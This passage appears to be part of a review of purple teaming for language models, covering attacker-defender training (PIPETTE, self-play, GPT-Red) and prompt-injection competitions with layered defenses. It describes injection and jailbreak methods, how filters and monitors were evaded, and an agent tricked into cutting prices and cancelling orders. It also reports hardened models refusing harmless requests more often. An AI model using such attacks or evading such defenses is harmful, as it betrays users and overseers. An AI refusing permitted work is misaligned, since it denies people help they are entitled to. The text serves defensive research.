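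There is less evidence that joint exercises improve defenses. Security Risk Advisors reports that organizations with two to four exercises a year achieved "significantly better results", and concludes that regular testing matters more than industry or budget. The announcement doesn't give the size of the difference. Organizations that can afford four exercises a year may also have more analysts and better tools, and those that repeat the same attacks will get better at detecting them. The comparison can't separate the effect of the exercises from other differences between the organizations.

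No published study appears to compare joint exercises with separate red-team reports, and independent before-and-after studies of purple teaming also seem to be missing. A fair comparison would give similar organizations the same attackers for the same number of working days. Some organizations would receive a report, others would take part in joint sessions, and all would then be tested with attacks that neither group had seen. The comparison would also have to count false positives, because a blue team that has just spent a week watching attacks succeed would be tempted to set its filters too strictly.

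## Controlled experiments that train attackers and defenders together

Language models are easier to experiment on than companies, because researchers can copy a model, train each copy against a different attacker, and test all the copies on attacks not used to train any of them. Several groups have done this since 2024, and some of them call it purple teaming. Their experiments bear on two questions that are hard to study with people: which attacks teach a defender the most, and whether a defender learns more from an attacker that keeps adapting to the repairs.

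### Break-fix cycles

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a repeated "break-fix" cycle used to make a family of small models safer. Staff assembled examples of safe behavior, trained the model on them, and used benchmarks to pick the best versions. A red team attacked those versions, and its findings guided the next round of training. The red team posed as users who asked directly for harmful content and as users who tried well-known jailbreaks.

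The red team worked independently of the people who trained the models, so each round consisted of a red-team report followed by a repair. After several rounds, Microsoft found that the models produced an average of 75 percent less harmful content on prompts the red team had used. This is good evidence that the trainers fixed the problems the red team found, but only weak evidence of how the models would handle attacks the team hadn't thought of.

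*Purple-teaming LLMs with Adversarial Defender Training* (2024), known as PAD, appeared in the same month. It argued that a ready-made set of attacks may miss a particular model's weaknesses, and that safety standards differ between cultures and change as people find new uses for the technology. PAD therefore aimed the training at the model's own weaknesses.

A fairer test of a repair lets the attacker search for new attacks. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) did this with an automated attacker and three models, with uneven results. On a Qwen model, attack success rates fell from 49 to 91 percent, depending on the setting, to between 8 and 31 percent. On a Llama model, they fell by at most 3 percentage points, although the attacker needed two to four times as many queries. Replaying only the old prompts would probably have made the Llama repair look more effective than it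 was.

### Does a more successful attacker teach more?

Red teams often present the number of successful attacks as a measure of their work. The first study of PIPETTE, a system that He and colleagues built to train models against prompt injection, tested whether that number also measures how much a defender can learn. If it does, a model trained on the more successful attacker's findings should be harder to break.

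The researchers used two automated attackers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many outputs and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. One is RL-Hammer. The other, from *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), learns by querying the defended model and observing its answers. Each attacker wrote injections for 560 task pairs, which combine a user's legitimate task with a harmful task that the injection should trigger. The researchers saved every injection that worked.

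PISmith was clearly the better attacker on Qwen3-4B, where it broke 385 of the task pairs (68.75 percent) at least once, compared with 187 (33.39 percent) for RL-Hammer. The two were close on Llama-8B, where PISmith broke 153 pairs and RL-Hammer broke 141.

The researchers then trained fresh copies of both models on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy the actions it would have taken without the injection. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the planted one. They tested every copy on 40 other task pairs with three attacks not used in training. One was a fixed set of injections that imitate the model's own message format. The other two were adaptive searches, which rewrote an injection up to about 250 times based on how the model responded. For each copy, the table gives the result of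 the most successful of the three attacks.

| Model and training method | Successes out of 40 after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Successes out of 40 after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 |

In three of the four rows, training on the collection from the more successful attacker produced the weaker model. But differences of one or two successes out of 40 are too small to trust. Even the gap between 11 and 19 (27.5 and 47.5 percent) is borderline. If the two results came from independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The tests used the same 40 pairs, however, so a proper comparison would need the result for each pair. Three out of four is not a strong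 pattern either, since four coin tosses give at least three heads 31 percent of the time. Each row also appears to come from one trained copy per collection, and a second training run might have given a different result.

The 40 pairs are also atypical, because He and colleagues picked ones on which simple attacks had already beaten the undefended Qwen3-4B. They limited the set because running the adaptive searches on all 420 available pairs could have taken 209,160 trials for each defense. A rate of 19 out of 40 is therefore a stress-test result and is weak evidence of how often an ordinary attack would succeed.

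Breaking 198 more task pairs brought the defender no visible benefit in this study, so the raw number of successes is a doubtful measure of a red team's value. The study doesn't establish that PISmith's attacks are worse training material.

### Measuring the variety of strategies

He and colleagues suspected that both attackers had found a few strategies that worked and reused them across tasks. They use "strategy" to mean the way an injection diverts the model from its user's task, such as claiming that the task is already finished or posing as a routine item on a to-do list. Both attackers have built-in incentives to vary their output, but these apply to wording rather than strategy. RL-Hammer could satisfy its incentive by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. PISmith explores less once it finds something that works.

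To compare strategies instead of wording, the researchers built a score in four steps:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and explains how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. A second program turns each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar explanations close together.
3. An algorithm searches for 32 basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce all the vectors. The researchers call this set a strategy dictionary.
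4. When a new injection arrives, another language model looks at the five most relevant basic strategies and rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain it. The rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the Explainability Score.

In the third step, the algorithm minimizes ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁, where X contains the explanations, D contains the basic strategies, and Γ gives the amount of each strategy in each explanation. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction of X, and the second penalizes explanations that draw on many strategies at once, which keeps the basic strategies distinct.

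In the fourth step, the grader splits an injection into components and gives the critical ones twice the weight of the others. For example, if an injection has two critical components and one minor one, and the dictionary covers the minor one and one of the critical ones, coverage is 3 out of 5, or 60 percent, which gives a rating of 2. The uncovered critical component lowers the rating to 1, the minimum, so the injection counts as completely new even though 60 percent of it is familiar.

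The researchers divided each attacker's run into intervals and checked how well the successful injections it had found so far explained the unseen injections that imitate message formats. RL-Hammer's score leveled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's score stayed flat or gradually fell after the first two intervals. Both attackers kept finding successful injections, but these did little to explain the unseen ones.

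PISmith's decline is a reason for caution about the score, because a growing collection can't lose a strategy it already contains. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies crowded out rarer ones when the algorithm rebuilt the dictionary. If so, the score depends on how often each strategy occurs as well as which strategies are present. The researchers also didn't check the grader against human judgments, and they measured coverage of only one family of unseen attacks.

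Still, the idea would help a human red team with fifty successful prompts decide whether they belong in fifty rows of a coverage table or in two. Virkud and colleagues found that security vendors label similar rules differently, and a similar method might make those labels more consistent.

### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE's own attacker earns an extra reward for successful injections that the dictionary explains poorly:

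- Novelty reward = success (1 or 0) × (1 − Explainability Score)

A successful injection with a score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1, and one with a score of 0.2 gets 0.8. A failed injection gets no reward, so the attacker gains nothing from nonsense that resembles no known strategy. The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the earlier strategies in it, so the attacker can't collect the reward repeatedly by cycling through them.

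PIPETTE's collection eventually explained the unseen injections much better, with scores of about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-8B. Models trained on it were also harder to break. For Qwen3-4B, the best of the three attacks succeeded on 8 of 40 pairs after reinforcement learning and on 1 of 40 after supervised fine-tuning. For Llama-8B, the counts were 4 and 2. Across all four settings, attacks succeeded on 15 of 160 pairs, compared with 33 for models trained on RL-Hammer's attacks and 43 for those trained on PISmith's. PIPETTE's collection gave the best result in every setting, so the evidence for its advantage is considerably stronger than the evidence for a difference between the two older attackers.

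It is less clear that variety was the cause. PIPETTE's attacker also broke the most task pairs (395 on Qwen3-4B and 230 on Llama-8B) and collected the most injections. It worked on 12 pairs per training step, while the other two attackers worked on four, so over the run it could visit each pair about five times rather than twice. He and colleagues acknowledge that the collections differ in size and sampling, and say they haven't shown that low coverage is the only cause of the difference. A better test would draw equal-sized samples from each collection on the same task pairs.

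### Training the defender with full knowledge of the attack

PIPETTE's defender first learns to check, before it acts, whether the latest document or tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for making these checks and for completing the user's task without carrying out the task planted by the attacker.

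With a single reward for the whole task, an agent that obeyed the injection and an agent that stopped working in response to it both score zero, although they need opposite corrections. PIPETTE adds a reward for each token (a word or piece of a word). During training, the developer knows which text the attacker planted, so the program can compare how likely each token would be if the model were told to ignore that text with how likely it would be if the model were told to obey it. Tokens that are more likely under the instruction to ignore the text gain reward, and tokens that are more likely under the instruction to obey it lose reward.

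He and colleagues added these components one at a time to Qwen3-4B and tested each version with the injections that imitate message formats. Converted from percentages to counts, the results are:

| Training | Injections that succeeded (of 420) | User tasks completed under attack (of 420) | Tasks completed without an attack (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 194 | 134 | 60 |
| Reward for the outcome | 15 | 191 | 58 |
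| Outcome reward and the two checks | 10 | 239 | 59 |
| Outcome reward, checks and token rewards | 6 | 244 | 63 |

The outcome reward accounts for nearly all of the added security. The checks mainly helped the agent finish its work, and it completed 48 more user tasks under attack. The last step added five more under attack and four without an attack, but gains that small could be luck.

The complete system also did well on larger models. The stronger of the two adaptive searches succeeded on 28 of the 40 selected pairs against the undefended Qwen3.6-27B, on 12 against a version trained with an earlier method, SecOPD, and on 2 against the PIPETTE version. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, successes fell from 37 to 4.

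These searches were weaker than the attacker the researchers set out to resist, whom they define as someone who knows how the defense works. The searches used their standard instructions, which contained nothing about PIPETTE, and a small model with 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks. A human red team in a joint exercise would know about the two checks and could target them directly.

### Attackers that change with the defender

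PIPETTE's attacker finishes its work before the defender starts training. In self-play, both sides keep learning, so each repair changes the problem the attacker faces. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to jailbreaks, with one model in both roles. The model rewrites a request to disguise its purpose and then answers the rewritten version. A separate model judges the exchange. The attacker scores if the answer is harmful or if the defender refuses a harmless request. The penalty for refusing harmless requests prevents the defender from winning by refusing everything.

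A short theoretical argument motivates the method. Suppose the defender scores zero for a refusal and below zero for a harmful answer, and training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior. The defender could always refuse, so its average score can't be negative. If any prompt could produce a harmful answer, the attacker would switch to that prompt and push the score below zero, which contradicts the equilibrium. The defender must therefore give only answers that the judging model rates as safe.

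Actual training falls well short of this. On the hardest jailbreak test Liu and colleagues ran, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 74 percent of prompts before training. Training on a fixed set of attacks lowered this to 51 percent, and self-play lowered it to 37 percent. On a set of well-known public jailbreaks, both trained models gave harmful answers about 10 percent of the time. The self-play model also resisted three adaptive attacks better than the original model did, but the researchers give no matching figures for the model trained on fixed attacks, so the two training methods can be compared directly only on prompts written in advance.

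The effect on the attacker may matter more for joint exercises. When the attacker trained against a defender that never changed, it used one tactic in 86 percent of its attacks, but in self-play no tactic exceeded 30 percent. A red team has a similar incentive to keep using whatever works if nobody repairs the holes it finds. Repairing a hole during the exercise forces the team to look elsewhere. A separate test can't do this because it delivers its findings in a single report at the end.

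*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains two separate models and argues that the attacker's goals and the defender's are different without being exact opposites. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, take up the same point for prompt injection. Their attacker can plant several injections during one task and revise the later ones after observing how the agent responded. They trained Qwen3.5-9B in several ways and tested each version on 1,187 attacked tasks:

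| Training | Attacked tasks in which the injection succeeded | User's task completed and injection resisted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Attacker and defender together | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Together, including earlier versions of each opponent | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, followed by supervised refinement | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Training the attacker and defender together lowered attack success by only 3 to 5 percentage points compared with training against fixed attacks. The training includes earlier opponents so that the defender doesn't forget old attacks while it learns to resist new ones. A much larger improvement came from the last step, in which the trained attackers challenged two stronger models and the defender learned to copy those models' safe, successful responses.

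Zhang and colleagues also tested how much each use of the trained attackers contributed. They gave the same refinement to an untrained model and to one that had trained with an attacker, using demonstrations collected under either fixed or trained attacks. With the untrained model and fixed-attack demonstrations, 15 percent of injections succeeded. Starting from the trained defender lowered this to 9 percent, using the trained-attack demonstrations lowered it to 6 percent, and doing both lowered it to 0.25 percent. The attackers therefore helped both as opponents and as a source of difficult examples for a stronger teacher. A company could use a human red team's attacks in the same two ways.

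The 0.25 percent rate did not hold against other attackers. When four attackers saved from the training each had two tries per task, at least one of the eight tries succeeded on 5 percent of tasks. On an outside test with 949 task pairs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the adaptive attacker, 14.1 percent of injections succeeded, compared with 15.8 percent for the version without the refinement. Most of the refinement's apparent security advantage therefore disappeared against an unfamiliar attacker. Zhang and colleagues note that their attacker and defender share a base model and that other attackers could expose weaknesses this training misses.

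OpenAI ran self-play on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computing power as the company uses for the equivalent training of its main models. A smaller controlled comparison trained defenders against three opponents: a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could try out its attacks on the defender first, and an attacker that learned throughout training. The defender facing the learning attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on tests kept out of training.

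However, an attacker that faced only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine different models, it learned to look for the weaknesses of each, and many attacks that worked on one failed on the others. A human red team that works with the same blue team for years could narrow its repertoire in a similar way, although human teams are not reinforcement learners. That would be a reason to bring in new attackers from time to time.

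OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. When the company tested the finished model against GPT-Red, under 4 percent of attacks succeeded. For attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, the share resisted rose from 5 percent with GPT-5.1 to 96 percent with GPT-5.6. Those two models differ in much more than this training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for self-play than the before-and-after figures.

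### The cost of hardening to usefulness

A defender can lower the attack success rate by completing fewer tasks overall. He et al. measured this by giving each trained model 97 ordinary tasks with no attack. Before this training, Qwen3-4B completed 60 of them and Llama-8B completed 39.

| Model and training method | Tasks completed after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | After PISmith's attacks | After PIPETTE's attacks |
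|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 53 | 59 | 58 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 48 | 52 | 57 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 29 | 25 | 34 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15 | 16 | 29 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the lowest attack success in every comparison, but Llama-8B lost more than half of its usefulness when trained this way on either of the older collections, and an agent that rarely finishes any task will also rarely finish a planted one. With PIPETTE's full defender training, Qwen3-4B completed 63 tasks and Llama-8B completed 40, so neither model became measurably less useful. Under attack, Qwen3.6-27B did become somewhat less useful, completing 39 of 40 user tasks before the training and 35 or 36 after it, depending on the search.

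Training against attacks can make a chatbot worse at ordinary conversation. Before safety training, Liu and colleagues' Qwen2.5-14B model won 37 percent of comparisons with a GPT-4-class model on a test of general helpfulness. It won 23 percent after training on fixed attacks and 21 percent after self-play. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training raised those rates to 36 and 38 percent. Self-play without the added conversations also kept the rate at 38 percent when the model did no private reasoning before writing. Training on attacks therefore doesn't always cause the loss, and the adaptive opponent doesn't explain it, since the loss was about as large after training on fixed attacks. *CoDeL* (2026), another system that trains attacker and defender in rounds, also includes clean versions of its tasks alongside the attacked ones.

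False positives rose even with that precaution. The self-play model refused about 3 percent of harmless requests written to look suspicious, compared with 1 percent for the model trained on fixed attacks. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, training a Granite model on the discovered attacks raised the number it recognized from 146 to 397 out of 400, and its false positives from 8 to 26 out of 400. A company would probably accept that trade if attacks were common. But if only one request in a thousand is an attack, a false-positive rate of 6.5 percent means the model wrongly flags about 65 harmless requests for every attack it catches.

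After their break-fix cycle, the Phi-3 models struck different balances between refusing unsafe prompts and answering safe ones. On a standard test, Phi-3-small refused 96.5 percent of unsafe prompts, but also 26.4 percent of safe ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79 percent of the unsafe prompts and 12.4 percent of the safe ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B did better than Phi-3-medium on both counts, refusing 81.5 percent of the unsafe prompts and 2.4 percent of the safe ones. Microsoft published no refusal rates from before the cycle, so readers can't tell how many of the false refusals the cycle caused.

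A score that combines safety and usefulness can still hide excessive refusals. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 12 hours to restore the safety of a Gemma model whose refusals had been removed. It worked alone, with repeated access to a set of test questions and no adaptive attacker. On new questions, judgments of harmful help fell from 470 to 1 out of 663, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0 to 25 out of 348. That increase exceeded the limit of five percentage points that Skye and Eam had set in advance for accepting the model. Yet its combined score was 93, compared with 80 for Google's official release, which had refused only 8 harmless requests.

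### Adaptation is not the same as cooperation

In all of these experiments, attacker and defender are opponents who adapt to each other without explaining what they do. Liu and colleagues deliberately hide each role's reasoning from the other. In a joint exercise, the two sides explain their reasoning to each other. The benefit of self-play is therefore evidence for repeated rounds of attack and repair, not for this exchange. A company could also get repeated rounds by ordering a separate report every month.

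There is some evidence that sharing information helps attackers. Zhang and colleagues varied what one trained attacker could see while it attacked an untrained agent. Its attacks succeeded 29.6 percent of the time when it saw neither the agent's actions nor its own earlier attempts, and 38.8 percent of the time when it saw both. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker who learned the result of each try did better than one who made the same number of independent tries. For the same reason, a red team with access to the blue team's logs would plausibly find more vulnerabilities, though the improvement might be smaller if its members can already read the chatbot's answers.

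No experiment has given one defender a list of successful attacks and another the same list with the attacker's explanation of why each one worked. The closest thing on the defending side is PIPETTE's token reward, which depends on knowing exactly what the attacker planted and made only a small difference. Comparing the two defenders would be cheap with language models and would test the main claim for joint exercises much more directly than self-play does.

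The experiments also harden only one layer, the model itself. Wallace and colleagues point out that their tests with GPT-Red leave out OpenAI's system-level safeguards and so overstate how often a real attacker would succeed. They did attack one live system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut a price to 50 cents, order a new item and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The whole system failed, but the published account doesn't describe what happened at each layer.

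He and colleagues tested filters on the same attacks as their hardened model, but as alternatives to it. Of 420 injections that imitate message formats, 1 succeeded against an untrained Qwen3-4B behind the PromptGuard filter, and 6 succeeded against the hardened model without a filter. If the attack that got past the filter is also among those six, stacking the two layers might not stop it. Stacking them could also lose much of the usefulness that the training had preserved, because the agent behind PromptGuard completed only 16 percent of its user tasks under this attack, compared with 58 percent for the hardened model.

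## Competitions in which attackers face several defenses

Public competitions come closer to the electricity supplier's situation than the training experiments do, because hundreds of people attack systems with several layers while the organizers log every attempt. The attackers and defenders are strangers or rivals rather than partners in a joint exercise, so the logs show how much of a coverage table a company could fill in without the two sides cooperating.

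### Teams that defended first and attacked afterwards

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes an early contest held at SaTML, an academic conference on secure machine learning. Each team first built a defense for a chatbot that held a six-character secret. The defense could have up to three layers: extra instructions to the model, a filter written in code, and a filter that used a language model to edit or refuse answers. The organizers also tested the defended chatbots on ordinary questions, so that nobody could win by refusing everything. They accepted 44 of the 72 defenses submitted.

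In the attack phase, teams could chat with any rival's defense but saw only the final answer, not what each layer had done. They could practice without limit on copies with random secrets, then had to extract a fixed secret in scored chats. 163 teams registered, and the attackers held 137,063 chats. They extracted a secret in only 4 percent of the chats but broke every defense at least once.

The models were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. The contest's observations on method remain more relevant. Two of the three prize-winning defense teams also won prizes as attackers. Many participants correctly assumed that their rivals had built defenses like their own. Building a defense probably helped teams to attack, although strong teams might have done well at both anyway. In a joint exercise, the red team would get similar knowledge from the blue team's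 explanations.

The layers also interacted in ways that separate tests would have missed. Hestia, one of the winning teams, noticed that six of the seven best defenses used Llama 2, even though GPT-3.5 was better at following instructions to keep the secret. The team thought this was because GPT-3.5, once an attack got past its instructions, could disguise the secret in whatever form the attacker requested, and the filters missed it. Llama 2 revealed the secret more easily but usually altered it only slightly, so the filters caught it. If Hestia was right, a company that chose between the models by testing them without the filters could have built a weaker system.

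### A coverage table from a competition log

Microsoft's contest, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLMail-Inject*, gave attackers much more information. Participants wrote emails to a fictional user whose AI assistant read the inbox. They won if an email made the assistant send a particular message to an outside address. The organizers told participants which defense they faced and how it worked, and after each attempt showed them which stages the email had passed. Participants could not see the assistant's answers, its standing instructions or the exact name of its email tool.

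The contest used four defenses, separately and stacked:

- A text classifier looked for wording typical of injections.
- A judge, which was another language model, decided whether an email contained an injection.
- TaskTracker read the assistant's internal activity for signs that it was drifting from the user's task.
- Spotlighting marked the emails as data, so that the assistant would be less likely to obey them.

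From December 2024 to February 2025, 621 people in 292 teams made 370,724 attempts. The log records whether a detector flagged each email and, separately, what the assistant did with it, even when the email had been flagged. That is the log-only arrangement the supplier needed for its own table. The published counts, which are rounded, give the following:

| | Assistant sent the exact message | Assistant sent a wrong message or none |
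|---|---|---|
| Detector flagged the email | 21,400 | 161,600 |
| No detector flagged the email | 3,000 | 177,000 |

About 9,000 other emails failed earlier because the assistant's search never retrieved them. Of the 180,000 unflagged emails, 7,200 made the assistant use its email tool, 6,100 got the address right and 3,000 also got the text right. An email that got only the text wrong counted as a loss in the contest, but the supplier would still have a problem if the wrong amount were credited to a stranger's account.

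The detectors flagged about half of all the emails that reached the assistant, but 88 percent of those that would have worked (21,400 of 24,400).

The table also shows that layers can stop more attacks together than their separate miss rates suggest. The detectors missed 50 percent of the emails and the assistant obeyed 7 percent, so multiplying the two rates predicts about 12,000 successes, four times the actual number. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the attack's goal, since flagged emails were much more likely to redirect the assistant. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* measured the opposite pattern, in which layers tended to miss the same attacks.

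Part of the effect may come from pooling different levels in one table. Levels with spotlighting alone had no detector, so every email in them counts as unflagged. In most of those levels, one of the two models almost never followed an injected instruction. Some participants also sent harmless emails to see how the defenses would react. Both the pooling and the harmless emails would add to the unflagged failures.

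Abdelnabi and colleagues' measures for individual layers don't all come from the same test. The share of teams is from the hardest level, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, while the number of attempts is an average over all levels. To measure detection, the researchers replayed 25,323 emails that had made an assistant use its email tool. To measure false positives, they ran the detectors on 1,000 real emails from the archive of the energy company Enron.

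| Defense | Teams that eventually beat it | Failed attempts before a team's first success | Injections caught on replay | Ordinary emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60% | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% | 4% |
| Language-model judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 5% |
| Stacked defenses | 17% | – | 99.8% | 10% |

Fewer than 1 percent of attempts succeeded, yet 60 percent of the teams that tried to beat the text classifier on the hardest level did so. The gap is large because teams faced no penalty for failed attempts. In a live service, 500 failed injections from one customer would probably trigger account monitoring, which the contest left out. Stacking the defenses gave the best protection but flagged one ordinary email in ten, which would be too many for a company that handles customers' letters.

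The organizers then used the log to repair the defenses. They had a language model study the attacks that had evaded the judge and rewrite the judge's instructions, updated the other detectors, and added a blocklist to stop paraphrases of attacks that had already worked. In March and April 2025, participants made another 90,916 attempts, and none beat the full stack when it protected GPT-4o-mini. Because the organizers made these changes together, the result doesn't show which repair mattered.

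The attackers had also improved. The original text classifier caught 60 percent of the injections from the first phase but only 42.5 percent of those from the second. Like a joint exercise, the contest went through attack, repair and rerun, but more than five weeks separated the two phases.

### What stacked defenses cost ordinary users

Gandalf is a public game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. In late 2024 its maker, the security company Lakera, ran a randomized version with 15,448 players, who sent 279,675 prompts. The game randomly assigned each player one of three models and one of three tasks (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025, *Gandalf the Red*). After two easy levels, players met three defenses in random order: a check for forbidden text, a second model that judged the exchange, and a long set of protective instructions. The last level combined all three.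 Players saw the chatbot's replies and a description that hinted at the defense.

Everyone who reached the last level had already beaten the three defenses separately. Only 3 to 6 percent of them, depending on the chatbot's task, beat the combination. The game counts a player who stops as a failure, so some of the others may have lost interest.

The researchers then replayed the last prompt of each session against all three defenses, because the game had not tested every prompt against every defense. Only 14.5 percent of these prompts were blocked by all three, so the defenses were catching different attacks.

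Blocking a request whenever any layer flags it gives the most security and the most false positives. Pfister and colleagues compare this rule with the alternatives by scoring each one:

- Value to the developer = (1 − λ) × security + λ × usefulness

Security is the share of attackers who fail, usefulness is the share of legitimate sessions that finish without a block, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of usefulness. Three layers can produce eight patterns of flags, which allow 256 blocking rules, few enough for a computer to try them all. Depending on λ, the best rule lay between blocking when any layer flags and blocking only when all three do. The supplier could make the same calculation from its log-only runs if it had also recorded each layer's response to legitimate letters.

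A defense's usefulness score depends on which legitimate requests a company tests it with. Pfister and colleagues tried 1,000 general chat prompts and 60 harmless ones that they had written to resemble attacks, and for most defenses the scores differed greatly between the two sets. Protective instructions also made the chatbot's answers shorter when it didn't refuse, a drawback that a count of false positives would miss.

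Gandalf also gives some evidence for account monitoring. Closing a session after three flags would have stopped 75 percent of the attacks that every layer missed, because the same players had triggered flags with earlier attempts. The effect on ordinary users is less certain, since the researchers had to assemble artificial user sessions from unrelated prompts.

### What a grid of matchups shows

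In these contests, participants attacked defenses built by the organizers or other teams. *ACEA* provides a common interface for testing any attacking program against any defending program with any model. If the defense blocks an attack, *ACEA* still sends it to the model but does not deliver the answer. It records which of four things ended the round: the defense blocked the request, the defense altered the answer, the model refused on its own, or the attack succeeded.

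Recording how each round ended is important because the score alone may not show whether the defense or the model stopped the attack. In one run of thirty rounds, a deliberately minimal filter had a perfect score because the attacker obtained nothing. But the filter had blocked nothing, and the model had refused all thirty attacks by itself. Attackers reporting from outside would have seen only thirty failures and might have credited the filter.

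To test the scoring, the developers ran one attacker against four defenses and several models. The grid shows the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Defense | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage filter run by a large model | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Three-stage filter run by a small model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimal filter run by a large model | 4% | 0% | 63% |
| Minimal filter run by a small model | 13% | 0% | 70% |

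A company that tested only with Gemini would conclude that the minimal filter was as good as the three-stage one. If it later switched to a cheaper model such as Ministral, most attacks could succeed. The average attack success rate of 28 percent against the weakest defense doesn't describe its performance with any of the three models. These differences are another reason to test a filter with a model that sometimes complies. Instructing GPT-4o to be as permissive as possible was not a substitute, because only 10 percent of attacks against the weakest defense then succeeded.

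The grid is still small. Most cells come from a single run, and the three runs behind the 13 percent figure gave 20, 0 and 20 percent. Every run also used the same attacker, so the results don't compare how the defenses perform against different attackers, which the arena seems best suited to test. Two defenses with the same average score could fail against different attackers, and a company would need to know that before deciding which to buy or whether to stack them.

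### How the brief shapes what testers find

The instructions given to testers also affect the result. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. It found thirteen ways in which instructions differed, including how narrowly they named the risk, whether they gave examples and what incentives they offered. One exercise asked people only to make the AI behave badly, while another named a risk area and listed its subcategories. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Such differences influence what testers look for, but the review can't isolate their effect because the exercises also had different testers and target systems.

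For a controlled comparison, the researchers took five real briefs written for human testers and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave all 45 briefs to the same attacking model, which wrote 100 attacks for each and tried them on five open-weight models. This produced 20,812 usable results.

| Feature of the brief | Attack success rate |
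|---|---|
| Names a broad area of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower area | 16.1% |
| Names a specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |

More specific briefs lowered the success rate for physical harm and for harm to people's autonomy, but the most specific briefs gave the highest rate for psychological harm. On GLM-5.2, one of the more heavily guarded models, the rate for physical harm fell from 13.9 percent with a broad brief to 5.3 percent with one that named a particular danger. A red team that asks only about the best-known dangers may therefore be testing a model where its defenses are strongest.

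Changing the kind of harm named in the brief shifted the odds of success by about 24 percent on average, and changing the model shifted them by about 31 percent. An attack success rate published without the brief is therefore hard to interpret, and Feffer and colleagues recommend disclosing the brief or at least describing it.

The findings on examples and definitions are weaker than they might seem from the number of attacks, because they rest on only five original briefs, which also differed in other ways. The attackers were language models, and people might respond differently. Examples may have helped because attackers could copy them, which would produce more successes with fewer techniques.

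This is a reason to treat the brief as part of the test in any exercise and to record it with the results. If the supplier asks testers to get money credited to a stranger's account, their failure is very weak evidence about whether they could have obtained a neighbor's address. Giving some testers a broad brief and others one of several narrow briefs would reduce the risk of missing such weaknesses. Graders need an exact definition of success even if the attackers don't get one.

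Testers also tend to treat a coverage table as a brief and fill in the rows they are given. This is a particular danger in a joint exercise, because if the blue team helps write the rows, the red team may inherit its blind spots. An engineer who forgot to connect the filter to uploads, for example, might also forget to list uploads as a route of attack. The red team could start testing before it sees the table, then add what it finds as new rows.

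### Quick wins, rival teams and the value of numbers

Prize rules influence what competitors look for as much as the written instructions do. In the SaTML contest, each scored chat took 50 points off a possible 1,050, so a team that needed 21 chats earned nothing beyond any bonus for speed. A team that had extracted a secret wasn't rewarded for finding another way past the same defense. LLMail-Inject didn't penalize failures, but it too rewarded only a team's first solution to each level. A coverage table requires work that these rules didn't reward, such as looking for other ways past a defense and documenting techniques that fail.

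The logs are repetitive. SaTML's 5,461 successful chats had only 408 different openings, judged by their first twenty characters, and fewer than half of the emails sent in LLMail-Inject were distinct. Prizes are one cause, but any attacker will reuse what works. Contests also give teams little reason to explain why an attack works or which layer it got past.

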